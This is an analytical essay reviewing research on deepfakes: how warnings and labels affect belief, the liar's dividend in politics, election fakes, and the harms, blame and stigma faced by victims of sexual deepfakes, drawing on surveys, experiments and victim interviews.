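Media literacy can protect people to some extent. In a trial that Andrew Guess and colleagues published in 2020, Americans who read a short list of tips for spotting false news became better at telling false headlines from mainstream ones, but they also trusted the mainstream headlines slightly less. The same tips made no measurable difference in a rural Indian sample. Warnings about deepfakes have done worse. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that people who had read a warning were more likely to dismiss political videos as fake, including real ones, and were no better at spotting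 the manipulated ones.

Labels are more specific because each concerns a single image. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, in two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing an AI-generated image that had circulated and that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading.

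All the labels reduced belief in the post's claims, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists often call an effect of 0.1 small and one of 0.2 medium. The wording made some difference. In the first experiment, a label saying that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.14, while one saying that someone had manipulated it lowered belief by 0.27. In the second, the largest effect, 0.34, came from a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people.

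The plain "AI-generated" label, similar to those several large platforms use, had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post. Sharing it as a joke may not matter much, but a friend who receives a copy without the label could take it seriously. Labeling an image as fake can also make it seem less wrongful, unless the image is sexual.

Wittenberg and colleagues showed people only misleading images, so they couldn't measure whether labels also reduce belief in honest ones. Other research they cite suggests this could happen. When researchers labelled news headlines as AI-generated, people found them less accurate whether or not they were true, because they assumed AI had made up the whole story. Conversely, if a platform labels most AI images but misses some, users may take the missing label as a sign that an image is real. A platform would be wise to keep strong warnings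 for images it has good reason to think misleading, and to avoid suggesting that it has checked everything else.

### The liar's dividend

If people know that fakes exist, a politician can also try to dismiss a real recording as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of doing so the *liar's dividend*. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

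Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. They either read a transcript or, in two of the experiments, watched the video. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician called the story false and misleading. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed his opponents and the media, to rally his supporters. Others read no response.

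The politician gained support by claiming that the written reports were false. Appeals to uncertainty raised his support by 0.19 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that tested both formats, and attacks on opponents raised it by 0.15 to 0.21. In the first of these experiments, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support him, compared with 32% to 34% of people who saw him claim that the report was false. The claim also helped him more than an apology did.

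Against video, the appeal to uncertainty failed both times, while the attack on opponents failed once and raised support by 0.14 the other time. These results are reassuring about deepfakes because they suggest people still trusted a video when a politician told them not to. But the last experiment took place in November 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI-generated video. People who have since made one on their phones may find the excuse more believable.

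Doubt may not explain the dividend, even for text. Schiff and colleagues expected the claims to work mainly by making people less sure that the scandal had happened, but the results on belief were mixed, and trust in the media did not generally fall. A simple denial that didn't mention misinformation also helped the politician about as much. Perhaps his supporters would have accepted any reason to stand by him. If so, better detection of fakes will do little to reduce the dividend. But a fact-check eliminated the politician's gains in a further experiment, so correcting the record may still be worthwhile.

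False claims of fakery can also harm much more than one politician's ratings. After Gabon's government released a video to show that the president was healthy, the allegation that it was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup.

### Deepfakes in elections

Before the 2024 elections, many people expected deepfakes to mislead voters on a large scale. For *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), Sippy, Enock and colleagues surveyed 1,403 British adults about a month before that year's general election. They asked about six political fakes that had circulated widely, including a recording of Keir Starmer swearing at his staff. People often think they remember things they never saw, so the survey also included fakes that the researchers had invented. After subtracting the false memories, Sippy and colleagues estimated that only 5.7% of people had come across the fakes that had actually circulated.

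Far more people feared deepfakes than had encountered them. More than 90% of respondents worried that deepfakes would increase distrust in information and manipulate public opinion, and most were not confident that they could spot one. Yet most still trusted the images, video and sound they found online. At least as of summer 2024, awareness of deepfakes had made people anxious but had not led them to dismiss everything.

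Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour resilience over restriction, reviewed 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, such as satire and content from campaigns that used AI openly. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, for example by cutting up a real video or captioning it falsely. This suggests that restricting image and voice generators would have removed only a small part of the political deception in those elections.

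Even a deepfake that reaches few people might still swing a close election if it appears the night before the vote, when nobody has time to check it. A deepfake could also affect the result without fooling anyone about a candidate, for instance by telling voters not to turn out, as deepfakes did in one Indian election. AI video has improved a great deal since 2024, so the evidence from that year is a poor guide to elections now.

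### Vigilance and institutions

Payment holds and security keys protect even someone the scammer has completely convinced, which is why they have achieved more than training. A bank can also learn from fraud against thousands of customers, while most people are already frightened when they first hear a cloned voice. An FBI initiative that contacts victims directly has notified more than 8,000 of them and reduced losses by over $500 million, according to HSToday. That is more than $60,000 a person. Advice to individuals costs little and sometimes helps, but it makes sense to treat it as a supplement and to put the legal responsibility on whoever can stop the payment.

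Newsrooms can check a recording before they broadcast it, and fact-checkers can publish corrections, but nobody can make voters wait for the results the way a bank can hold a payment for a day. Most people also wouldn't want the government to have the power to delay political speech. Adapting to political fakes will probably depend more on ordinary judgement than adapting to bank fraud does, and so far people's judgement has held up better than predicted.

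Even in banking, preventing a loss is better than refunding it. In a survey by the British regulator, 85% of scam victims reported long-term effects, and Frontier Economics points out that a refund doesn't remove the shame and self-doubt.

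## Would sexual deepfakes stop hurting people if nobody believed them?

A cloned voice or a fake speech fails if nobody believes it. The philosopher Thomas Wells thinks that sexual deepfakes could fail in the same way. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A stranger can now make a realistic sexual fake of anyone.
2. Everyone knows this.
3. People who see a sexual picture of someone therefore learn nothing about her.
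4. If they learn nothing about her, her privacy is intact.
5. The right response to such a picture is a shrug.

The claim that viewers learn nothing rests on the same reasoning as the voter's doubts about a recorded bribe. If a sexual picture of a woman is equally likely to appear whether or not she posed for one, seeing it should not change a viewer's opinion of her. Concluding that the picture therefore doesn't hurt her requires a further assumption, that whatever hurts her depends on what other people believe about her. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

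Almost anyone can become a target. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. More than 14% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them.

Not everyone knows about fakes yet. For *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 women aged 18 to 45. One, who had travelled around Bangladesh for an NGO, said most people there did not know that anyone could make such fakes. The women's main fear was that people would treat a fake as proof. Wells could fairly reply that this is a reason to inform people faster.

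### What general disbelief could achieve

Some of the harm depends on belief. Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 victims in Australia in June 2024. One of them, whom they call Taylor, was at work when people began messaging her about an account in her name on OnlyFans, a site known for selling sexual content. Someone had filled it with her own photos and with pictures of her face on another woman's naked body. An employer who believed the account was hers might have dismissed her, and *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) reports that victims of intimate image abuse do sometimes lose jobs this way. An employer who knows that such pictures prove nothing has no reason to punish anyone for them.

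Wells also thinks that fakes could help people whose real pictures leak, because they could plausibly say that the pictures were fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 sexual pictures of employees circulate at a large company. Five are real leaks, 95 are fakes, and nobody can tell which are which. A colleague who sees one should put the chance that it is real at 5%, so the five women whose pictures leaked can plausibly deny that they are real. But that deniability depends on the abuse of the 95 women whose pictures somebody faked. With only five fakes, the chance would be 50%, and a denial would not be very convincing.

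There is little evidence that such denials work. The closest evidence is probably from Schiff and colleagues' experiments, in which politicians' false denials worked better against text than against video, but none involved sexual pictures. An ex-partner may also recognise a real picture from a scar or the wallpaper. General disbelief would also protect abusers. A man who had filmed himself assaulting someone could call the film a fake, and the victim's best evidence would count for less.

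Having to deny a picture also harms the person who must do it. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, call this *illocutionary harm*, in which someone illegitimately forces a person to say something she would rather not say. They recount a legend about Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly wanted to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. He knew that nobody would believe it, but he wanted to make the man deny it. On their view, the opponent would have been harmed even if everyone had accepted his denial at once.

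They also give a gentler example. In 2001 a tabloid published real photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. She didn't want to deny being a lesbian but wasn't ready to talk about it, so she avoided the subject for several years, and respectable publications let her. Rini and Cohen point out that a convincing fake video of her coming out would have forced her to confirm or deny it. A woman whose real nude pictures leak faces much the same choice. Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, thinks the law should permit people to lie about such things, since a lie may be the only effective way to keep a private matter private. That makes Wells's deniability more respectable, but she would still have to lie.

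### Blackmail

A blackmailer has little leverage if nobody would believe the picture. Zara, one of the victims in Australia, had a friend who threatened to edit a photo of her into a nude and tell people she had sent it to him, and he told her that no one would know. His threat would have been much less frightening if everyone assumed that such pictures were fake.

Four of the victims described demands for money from people they had met online. Lincoln, for example, had a video call with a stranger who tried to get him to undress. He refused, hung up and blocked the caller. The stranger then turned a shirtless photo from Lincoln's social media into a sexual picture and threatened to send it to Lincoln's friends unless he paid. Lincoln refused, and at least one friend received the picture.

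In the past, Lincoln's refusal to undress would probably have ended the blackmail attempt. Now the blackmailer can use a fake, even if it is a weaker threat than a real picture. Suppose he used to get a compromising picture from 1 in every 100 people he contacted, and half of those people paid. With fakes he can threaten all 100, and if two pay, he collects four times as much. Flynn and colleagues warn that easy fakes may make these scams more common, but their interviews can't show whether growing disbelief will offset that.

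### Do onlookers mind less when they know a picture is fake?

In the main study of three in Kugler and Pace's *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), a representative sample of American adults judged pornographic deepfakes made without consent to be extremely harmful, and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for their makers. Labelling the videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrongful, though it made non-sexual deepfakes seem substantially less so. Non-sexual deepfakes also seemed less wrongful if they didn't show the person doing something disreputable, such as taking illegal drugs.

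In one of two follow-up studies, people judged making and sharing a pornographic deepfake to be as harmful as sharing a real intimate video without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. These results are hard to reconcile with Wells's argument, because if people objected to sexual deepfakes only because they mislead, the label should have helped with those too.

But the studies measured onlookers' judgements, not victims' suffering. Onlookers might wrongly think that a labelled deepfake hurts a woman as much as an unlabelled one. They might also have expected other viewers to miss the label.

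Other surveys have found less uniform views. Keren-Paz cites one covering ten countries, in which people thought that sharing a real intimate picture deserved criminal punishment significantly more than sharing a deepfake did. Flynn and colleagues describe an American survey in which most people objected to making sexual deepfakes but were more tolerant of searching for and watching them. Those who found making deepfakes acceptable most often said that the deepfakes did no harm.

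People may think worse of someone because of a claim they don't believe. Keren-Paz reports research by the psychologist Daniel Wegner in which the sentence "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" damaged Jeanie's reputation about as much as one saying she did. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor makes a similar point about deepfakes in Wired's *The debate on deepfake porn misses the point* (2023): "Whether or not they're fake, the impression still lasts."

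It is unclear how far Wegner's result applies to deepfakes. Someone who says that Jeanie did not slap her brother implies that somebody wondered whether she did, but people would infer very little from a fake in a society where everyone had been faked. Readers also knew nothing else about Jeanie, while a woman's friends know a great deal about her. However, a realistic picture is harder to put out of mind than a sentence.

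### Victims' own accounts

A sexual deepfake can hurt the woman it depicts even though she normally knows it is fake, so the harm doesn't come only from what other people believe. Jess Asato, a British MP, has seen pictures of herself that someone had used AI to undress. She told the BBC that she knew they were AI but that "viscerally inside it's very, very realistic", which made them really difficult to look at. *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* (Fisher, 2026) compares this to being terrified when you look down from a tall building, even though you know you are safe. Such emotions are *recalcitrant*, meaning that they clash with what the person believes.

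Wells could answer that people might get used to fakes of themselves, as window cleaners get used to heights. To some extent they might, but window cleaners aren't facing something made to frighten them. Fisher thinks victims are also horrified that somebody felt entitled to strip them, a motive that is real even though the picture's content isn't.

Several of the Australian victims spoke in these terms. Stella's ex-partner put her face on pornographic pictures when she was leaving him. She said he wanted to control her and humiliate her in front of her family. Ashanti, whose abuser was a classmate, thought the aim was to make women feel "less than and dehumanized". Both women described an attack on their standing more than a lie about what they had done.

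Others played down the harm. Someone had passed around a fake nude of Emilia by AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby phones, and she called it a stupid joke that went too far. Page did not think her case was serious enough to report. Flynn and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this may be a way of coping, but some people may also be hurt less than others. These interviews can't separate the harm of people believing a fake from the harm of being exposed, since a victim rarely knows who believed what, and the researchers were mainly studying what people did and why.

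The case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, suggests that a sexual deepfake can hurt someone even when few people believe it. In 2018 somebody retaliated for her outspoken work by circulating a pornographic video with her face in it. She could tell that the body wasn't hers, and Mahr writes that few people believed the video was real. It still set off a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats. Ayyub went to hospital with heart palpitations and anxiety, and she has since censored what she posts online, according to Keren-Paz.

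In one case, dismissing a sexualized image does seem to have worked. In January 2015, a leaflet for a rock concert in Israel showed Ayelet Shaked, then a right-wing member of parliament, half undressed beside a crowd of aliens. Nobody could have taken it for a photograph. Her spokesperson wished the publishers good mental health, and a few months later she became a minister. Keren-Paz thinks the leaflet still wronged her, because it used her sex to humiliate her instead of attacking her politics. But it set off no campaign of harassment, and Shaked had power and a spokesperson, unlike a student whose classmates are passing a picture around.

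The interviews in Bangladesh suggest that people can also blame a victim without believing the video is real. One woman said that if you tell the police a fake video of you has gone viral, they look at you as if it were your fault and ask why you shared your photos. An officer can ask this even if he doesn't think the video is real, because he is blaming her for sharing photos of herself.

Sultana and colleagues conclude more generally that people blame women "even when content was known to be fake", but in most of their examples it is less clear that people knew. Riya, a 23-year-old student, was pressured to resign from every student organisation she belonged to after her peers spread sexual pictures with her face in them. Her mother told her to give up her studies. The people who pressured her to resign may have believed the pictures, or they may only have disliked the scandal. Not all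 15 women in the study had been targets, so part of what they described is what they expected to happen.

### What is wrong with a picture that fools nobody?

Some philosophers think a sexual deepfake wrongs a woman because it uses her likeness against her will. De Ruiter (2021) thinks the distinctive wrong is portraying people in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed, because a person's face and voice are closely tied to her identity. *Deepfakes at face value* defends the related view that people have a legitimate interest in deciding how others may use their image, so a deepfake can wrong someone without harming her.

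Benn (2025) argues in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* that making a sexual image of someone requires its own consent, separate from consent to sex. A couple who agree to have sex have not agreed to be filmed, so a hidden camera in their holiday flat wrongs them even though nothing was wrong with the sex. Benn then argues that editing an image doesn't remove the need for consent. A photograph is still of you after somebody crops it or adds a filter, and she sees no sharp line between a filter and a deepfake.

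Editing a photograph can also create a need for consent where there was none. Benn borrows an example from fellow philosopher Michael Rea, about a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe that was not pornography in *Life* magazine but would have been in *Hustler*. The two magazines' readers could be expected to treat it differently. Putting a woman's face into a sexual scene changes her photograph in the same way, so the maker needs her consent for that too.

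Benn agrees with Wells that a deepfake leaves the woman's privacy intact, because the picture only simulates a view of her private life and nobody has intruded on it. But Benn doesn't think privacy was the real objection. Keren-Paz disagrees with both and argues that a whole subject can be private, whether what people say about it is true or false. If the size of a man's penis is nobody else's business, publishing a wrong figure invades his privacy as much as publishing the right one. English law already protects false private information to a large extent.

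Keren-Paz is less certain about pictures that everyone knows are fake, because they are closer to opinion or fantasy, but on balance he would let victims sue over those too. He quotes the American legal scholar Melville Nimmer, who considered a young woman whose face someone had put on another woman's nude body. Nimmer wrote in 1968 that her humiliation "would have nothing to do with truth or falsity".

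Rini and Cohen place more emphasis on power. On the forums where people traded early deepfakes, users casually requested particular actresses in particular sex acts. Some asked for ex-girlfriends or acquaintances. Anyone who only wanted sexual pictures could have found them without naming a woman, so Rini and Cohen think part of the appeal was making a specific person appear to do whatever the user demanded. They call this *virtual domination*.

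Mahr calls sexual deepfakes *visual coercion* and thinks their aim is often to expose and degrade the target rather than to convince anybody. On this account, the falseness of the picture can even make the injury worse, because it shows that the maker can attach any degrading story to her public identity.

Another argument is that making and watching sexual deepfakes, almost all of which show women, may lower women's standing in general. Benn is sympathetic to this argument but points out that it doesn't explain what complaint the particular woman in the picture has.

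All these accounts explain why such a picture is wrong, which is slightly different from explaining why it hurts. Benn's argument would apply even in a society that attached no shame to sex. She considers this a strength, because an objection based on stigma would no longer apply if the stigma disappeared. Wells could accept everything Benn says about consent and still expect women in that society to suffer less from such pictures.

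### Pictures that the maker keeps to himself

Few people think a man wrongs a colleague by having a sexual fantasy about her, and a deepfake he makes of her but never shows anyone seems a lot like a fantasy. This makes it hard to explain why making the deepfake would be wrong, a difficulty philosophers call the pervert's dilemma. It divides people who otherwise agree that deception isn't the main problem with sexual deepfakes.

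On Benn's argument, making the picture is wrong even if the man keeps it private, because he needed the woman's consent. Keren-Paz thinks neither criminal nor civil law should punish this. In his view, sexual objectification becomes harmful when it is communicated to the woman or to somebody else, so a man who fantasises about a colleague does her no harm until he tells her or other colleagues.

But Keren-Paz would hold the maker responsible if the picture leaked, even by accident, much as English law holds a landowner responsible for water that escapes from his reservoir. He also sees a good case for letting a woman sue if she merely learns that the picture exists. The legal scholars Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak, whom he cites, would go further and make creation a crime even if the victim never finds out.

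Some philosophers take a middle position, based on a right not to have others tamper with your social identity, which is roughly how other people know you. In their view, posting a deepfake violates that right. Making one for private use is worrying but may not be wrong in itself, because the maker need not intend to change how anyone sees the person depicted.

A picture can't distress a woman who never hears about it, but she could hear about it if someone else finds it on the maker's phone. All ten perpetrators whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed had both made and shared pictures. That is a small sample of volunteers, though, and someone who had never told anyone about their pictures might be less likely to volunteer.

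The disagreement affects which measures can work. If the wrong occurs when he makes the picture, only measures that stop him from making it can prevent the wrong. If it occurs when he shows the picture to someone, deleting the picture before then is enough.

### Why it matters who receives the picture

A sexual deepfake can humiliate a woman without deceiving anyone, much as spitting at her in the street would, particularly when the people who see it know her. The Australian perpetrators most often sent their pictures to the victim, to the victim's friends and family, or to their own friends. One of them, Jesse, posted sexual fakes of a former partner in WhatsApp groups connected with their workplace, and in one that included her adult daughter. Even if the daughter knew at once that the pictures were fake, she would still have known that somebody wanted her to see her mother like that, and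 her mother would have known that she had seen them.

Wells is therefore only half right that viewers learn nothing. They learn nothing about the woman's body or sex life, but they do learn that someone holds her in contempt and, if nothing happens to him, that he can show it safely. Zara thought her friend's message was "I can do this, and there's nothing you can do about it", which can be true even if nobody believes the picture.

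Some makers rely on viewers knowing that the pictures are fake. Idris, another of the perpetrators, made sexual fakes of a male friend whom others teased for "acting a bit gay". He thought such pictures do harm when someone tries to pass them off as real, but not when they are clearly a joke. His view is close to Wells's argument, though he had an interest in accepting it. The point of his joke was still to ridicule his friend, even though it depended on everyone knowing that the picture was fake.

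The argument that people could learn to shrug off sexual deepfakes is much stronger when nobody has been singled out. If a program generated nude pictures of every user of a social network, any one woman's picture would show very little about what anyone thought of her, and people might come to treat it like spam. But for most of the pictures described here, somebody chose the person and often the audience too.

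A woman benefits if her manager shrugs off the picture and treats her as he did before, but not if the police shrug off her complaint and leave her to deal with it alone. When Talia, another of the Australian victims, called the police, they told her to just delete the photo. Kim reported hers twice, and the police advised her to change her phone number. No perpetrator in the study had faced any legal penalty. A boy who sees adults respond like this could reasonably conclude that he is free to do it again.

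### How much of the harm could disbelief remove?

Disbelief could prevent most of the harm done by people who mistake a deepfake for a real picture, such as an employer who thinks a woman sells sexual pictures or parents who think their daughter posed for one. In Bangladesh, where the women mainly feared that people would believe a fake, this kind of harm may account for most of the total harm.

Awareness would also protect people from a danger Rini and Cohen describe, where someone uses fake recordings to make a person doubt her own memory. They cite an experiment in which people who saw a doctored video of themselves cheating at a gambling game were willing to sign a confession. Such a video should be less convincing to someone who knows how easily one can be faked, though Rini and Cohen doubt that she could ever be completely sure.

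Disbelief would help much less with Asato's reaction to the pictures of herself, the threats against Ayyub or Stella's humiliation in front of her family. Mahr similarly thinks that public scepticism does little when the maker's purpose is to harass or humiliate.

No study has measured how much of the harm depends on belief, but a rough estimate is enough for some decisions. In the earlier worked example, disbelief would have to remove about 99.5% of the harm to replace a ban on a nudification tool, and it would fall well short of that even if most of the harm depended on belief. It would have to remove only half the harm to replace the crude filter on a general image editor, which it might or might not do.

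Employers and schools can get much of the benefit without waiting for everyone to become a sceptic. They could refuse to punish anyone for appearing in a sexual picture spread without her consent, whether real or fake. Nobody would then have to establish which it was, and the rule would apply even if a manager was sure the picture was genuine. Keren-Paz makes a similar point about lawsuits, where arguing over whether a private matter is true draws attention to what the victim wants left alone. The rule would also protect women whose real pictures have leaked, without needing 95 fakes to hide them.

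## How much of the damage comes from blame, and can blame be reduced?

A workplace rule can stop a manager from punishing a victim over a sexual picture, but it has little influence on how her friends, her mother or the police officer who takes her complaint respond. Much of what happens to her depends on those responses.

*Stigma* is a mark against someone that leads others to think less of her and treat her worse. *Victim blaming* means holding her responsible for what somebody else did to her, and *self-blame* means she holds herself responsible. Stigma and blame usually come together, but students can laugh at a classmate's fake nude without thinking that she did anything to bring it about.

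### How a picture leads to depression, isolation or a lost job

The most direct harm comes from people with power over the victim. *Image-Based Sexual Abuse Associated Factors* (Paradiso, Rollè and Trombetta, 2023) describes interviews with 27 Nigerian women about the release of their intimate pictures or videos. All of the women were blamed, for instance for having sex before marriage. Some lost their jobs, and some schools expelled students after learning about the pictures.

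A victim can also lose her job without being dismissed. *Outcomes of image-based sexual abuse among young people* (Hellevik, Haugen and Överlien, 2025) reports that some victims quit and moved away out of severe embarrassment. Similarly, a victim can become isolated because her friends drop her or because she avoids them, worried about what they might be thinking. Either kind of isolation could make her depressed.

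Other people often lead victims to blame themselves. In one British study that Hellevik and colleagues reviewed, bullying led a victim to reinterpret what had happened as her own mistake. But victims can also blame themselves without prompting. *Addressing the mental health needs of victims-survivors of technology-assisted child sexual abuse* quotes one who felt responsible for having "encouraged it when the chat got more sexual". A deepfake victim has no such chat to regret, but she may regret posting the photo that was altered.

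Expecting blame can harm victims even if nobody blames them. The same study found that victims worried that anyone who saw the pictures would judge them, and that some put off getting help because they thought the pictures made them look unworthy of it. Mitchell, Jones and colleagues (2025) report in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse* that young people rarely disclose this kind of abuse. If a girl tells nobody, she gets no counselling, and her school has no reason to look for the boy who made the picture.

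Some of the harm seems to occur without anyone reacting to the pictures. Paradiso and colleagues describe victims who constantly checked pornography sites in case their pictures had reappeared. In *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026), Flynn, Eaton and colleagues return to their interviews with 15 Australian victims of sexual deepfakes. One victim, Zara, spoke of bad anxiety because of "the constant potential for something like that being shared". Stigma may still contribute to this fear, because she would have less to dread if nobody thought worse of people in such pictures.

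### What happens to victims

Hellevik and colleagues found only 12 studies of outcomes for people aged 10 to 24 that met their standards. Ten were qualitative, based mainly on interviews in which young people described how the abuse had affected them. The last column below is a judgement about each outcome, not a finding of the review.

| Outcome | Studies reporting it | Does it depend on other people's reactions? |
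|---|---|---|
| Shock or fear | 6 | Partly, if she fears what they will think |
| Shame | 4 | Probably to a large extent |
| Bullying | 4 | Yes |
| Harassment | 3 | Yes |
| Moving to another school | 3 | Probably to a large extent |
| Depression | 2 | Unclear |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1 | Unclear |

These counts show how many studies mentioned an outcome, so they are weak evidence of how common it is. The largest study surveyed 572 people aged 13 to 17 who had been threatened with sexual images, and about one in ten had moved to a new neighbourhood or town because of it. They had volunteered through social media, so they may have been worse affected than most. All 12 studies appeared between 2017 and 2022 and, according to the review, may not reflect newer technology.

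Paradiso and colleagues reviewed 17 studies, mostly of adults, and found a similar range of harms, including anxiety, depression, withdrawal from friends and lost work. Sixteen of the 17 were cross-sectional, so they collected data from each person only once. Where the studies measured the strength of an association, it was small or occasionally moderate.

In a survey of 728 Swedish pupils, those whose sexual pictures someone had shared without permission were more depressed than other pupils, but their self-esteem was not measurably lower (Sciacca, Mazzone and colleagues, 2023, *Nonconsensual Dissemination of Sexual Images Among Adolescents*). If blame harmed victims mainly by convincing them that they were worthless, we would expect their self-esteem to be lower too. But the survey identified victims by a single question, so it is only weak evidence against that explanation.

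### Can the studies separate the violation from the reactions?

Most studies can't separate the harm caused by blame from the harm caused by the violation itself. A girl whose picture spreads through her school suffers the violation and the gossip in the same week, so an interviewer who meets her a year later can only ask her which was worse.

One-time surveys also can't show that the abuse came before the depression. *Sexual Harassment and Abuse in Young Adulthood and Mental Health Outcomes* followed people from about the age of 18. Those who had clinically significant depression or anxiety at the start were more likely to report sexual harassment or abuse at some point. So some of the depression that surveys find among victims may have started before the abuse.

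Comparing girls with boys gives a rough indication of how much harm comes from blame. In British and Canadian schools, according to Hellevik and colleagues, girls whose pictures spread were shamed and excluded, while boys were teased light-heartedly or even praised. If the boys suffered much less from a similar violation, the reactions could explain the difference. But the review doesn't report how those boys felt, and Sciacca and colleagues cite evidence that boys can suffer serious psychological harm too.

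The best measurements of reactions to victims come from research on sexual assault. Thoresen, Blix and colleagues (2025), in *Social reactions to disclosure and perceived social support*, questioned 173 women in Norway who had been sexually assaulted within the previous six months and had told someone. About 32% had at least sometimes been told that they were irresponsible or not cautious enough, and 30% that they could have done more to prevent the assault. Support was far more common, with 85% having been told that it wasn't their fault.

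Thoresen and colleagues then compared the women's symptoms, adjusting for the kind of assault, earlier abuse and general social support. Women who had met with more of what they call *unsupportive acknowledgement* had more severe post-traumatic stress. This behaviour includes taking over the victim's decisions, telling her to stop thinking about the assault, and getting so upset that she has to comfort the person she told. Blame was measured on a separate scale. Clumsy help may therefore matter as much as blame, and it should be easier to correct, because the people giving it mean well. But this study was also cross-sectional, and women with severe symptoms may attract more of this behaviour. It also leaves out women who told nobody, perhaps because they expected blame.

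A better study would measure the mental health of thousands of pupils before any picture spread and keep following them. Whenever a picture spread, the researchers would record who saw it, whether they believed it and how they treated the victim. Even then, popular girls might get kinder reactions and also recover faster for other reasons. To rule that out, researchers could train randomly chosen schools in how to respond, then compare victims there with victims in the other schools. They would have to survey every pupil, because good training should encourage more victims to come forward, so counting only reports would make the trained schools look worse.

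Such a trial would have to be large, because detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in depression takes about 400 victims in each group. In one American survey that Flynn and colleagues cite, 6% of people aged 13 to 20 said they had been targets of a sexual deepfake. If 6% of pupils became targets during the trial, each group would need nearly 7,000 pupils, and more in practice because pupils at the same school resemble each other. The trial would be expensive, but medical researchers often run trials that cost as much.

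### Who gets blamed?

Research on blame is easier because the subjects are onlookers and researchers can change one detail of a story at a time. *An Exploration of Victim Blaming and Bystander Intervention* (Parton and Rogers, 2026) reviewed 31 studies from five English-speaking countries. The clearest pattern is that people blame victims more when the victims took the pictures themselves. Onlookers are also less willing to step in for these victims. Men usually blame victims more than women do, though a few studies found no difference or the reverse. Several studies found that police blamed victims, which made victims less likely to report.

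In one experiment by the researcher Zvi, the victim had photographed herself only for her own use and did not know how the pictures got online. Participants still blamed her more than a woman whose ex-partner had secretly photographed her.

This suggests people would blame the victim of a deepfake less, because she never posed naked for anyone. The best test so far is Eaton, Scott and colleagues' *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*. In November 2024 they showed each of 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia one of six AI-generated nude images, of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man. The three women had the same body apart from skin colour, and so did the three men. Participants knew the image showed no real person. The researchers asked them to imagine that somebody had taken a clothed photo from the person's social media page, used an app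 to remove the clothes and posted the result.

Participants then rated the victim's blame, the perpetrator's responsibility and the harm, each from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). One of the questions on blame was whether someone who posts a photo online gives up the right to decide whether it becomes a deepfake. The table gives the average ratings for the creation of the picture.

| Group | Blame of the victim | Harm to the victim |
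|---|---|---|
| Female victims | 2.35 | 4.17 |
| Male victims | 2.42 | 4.04 |
| Black victims | 2.40 | 4.08 |
| East Asian victims | 2.41 | 4.13 |
| White victims | 2.35 | 4.12 |
| Rated by Americans | 2.58 | 3.96 |
| Rated by British people | 2.26 | 4.17 |
| Rated by Australians | 2.32 | 4.19 |

Eaton and colleagues had predicted more blame for women and for Black victims, and found neither. People did think that women suffered slightly more than men. American participants thought that a Black woman suffered less (3.78) than an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11), a gap that did not appear in Britain or Australia. Men saw less harm than women did and held the perpetrator slightly less responsible. (The paper also reports no significant difference between men and women in how much they blamed the victim. Its printed averages for blame over the sharing of the picture are 2.61 for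 men and 2.34 for women, which look too far apart for that in such a large sample.)

Most of these differences are small, but the overall level of blame is more striking. It averaged 2.35, about a third of the way up the scale, even though everyone knew that the victim had only posted an ordinary photo. This blame can't come from believing that she posed naked, so teaching people about deepfakes won't remove it.

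Eaton and colleagues had no comparison group that judged a real picture, so their experiment can't show whether deepfakes attract less blame. Comparing it with an Italian experiment doesn't support that idea. In *From Non-Traditional Sexual Behavior to Non-Legitimate Victims*, Pacilli, Pagliaro and colleagues (2024) asked 597 adults about Paola, whose former partner had used a WhatsApp group at work to post a real video of them having sex. Her average blame rating was also 2.35, but on a scale from 1 to 7, so it was less than a quarter of the way up. The questions were different, and the Italian participants were younger and mostly women, so this comparison can't settle the matter either.

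### Virtue and willingness to help

The Italian experiment varied two details of Paola's story. She and the man, Giorgio, had either been together for five years or gone on a single date, and either she or he had asked to film the sex.

People blamed Paola more after a single date (2.59) than after a long relationship (2.11), and rated her as slightly less moral. Who had asked to film made no significant difference to how much they blamed her, but they were less willing to help her if filming had been her idea (an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 5.59). So an onlooker may say that a woman isn't to blame and still be less willing to support her.

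The observers' attitudes mattered far more than Paola's behaviour. Their scores on a sexism questionnaire accounted for about 24% of the variation in blame, after allowing for the other factors, while the length of the relationship accounted for 3%. A woman who behaves more conventionally would therefore gain little protection from blame. These results don't show that a lesson on sexism would reduce blame, though, because the researchers only measured sexism and didn't try to change it.

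People who blamed Paola less were more willing to help her, but the correlation was only −0.26, so blame accounted for about 7% of the variation in willingness to help. A programme that reduces blame may leave most onlookers as passive as before unless it also teaches them what to do.

### Can blame be lowered?

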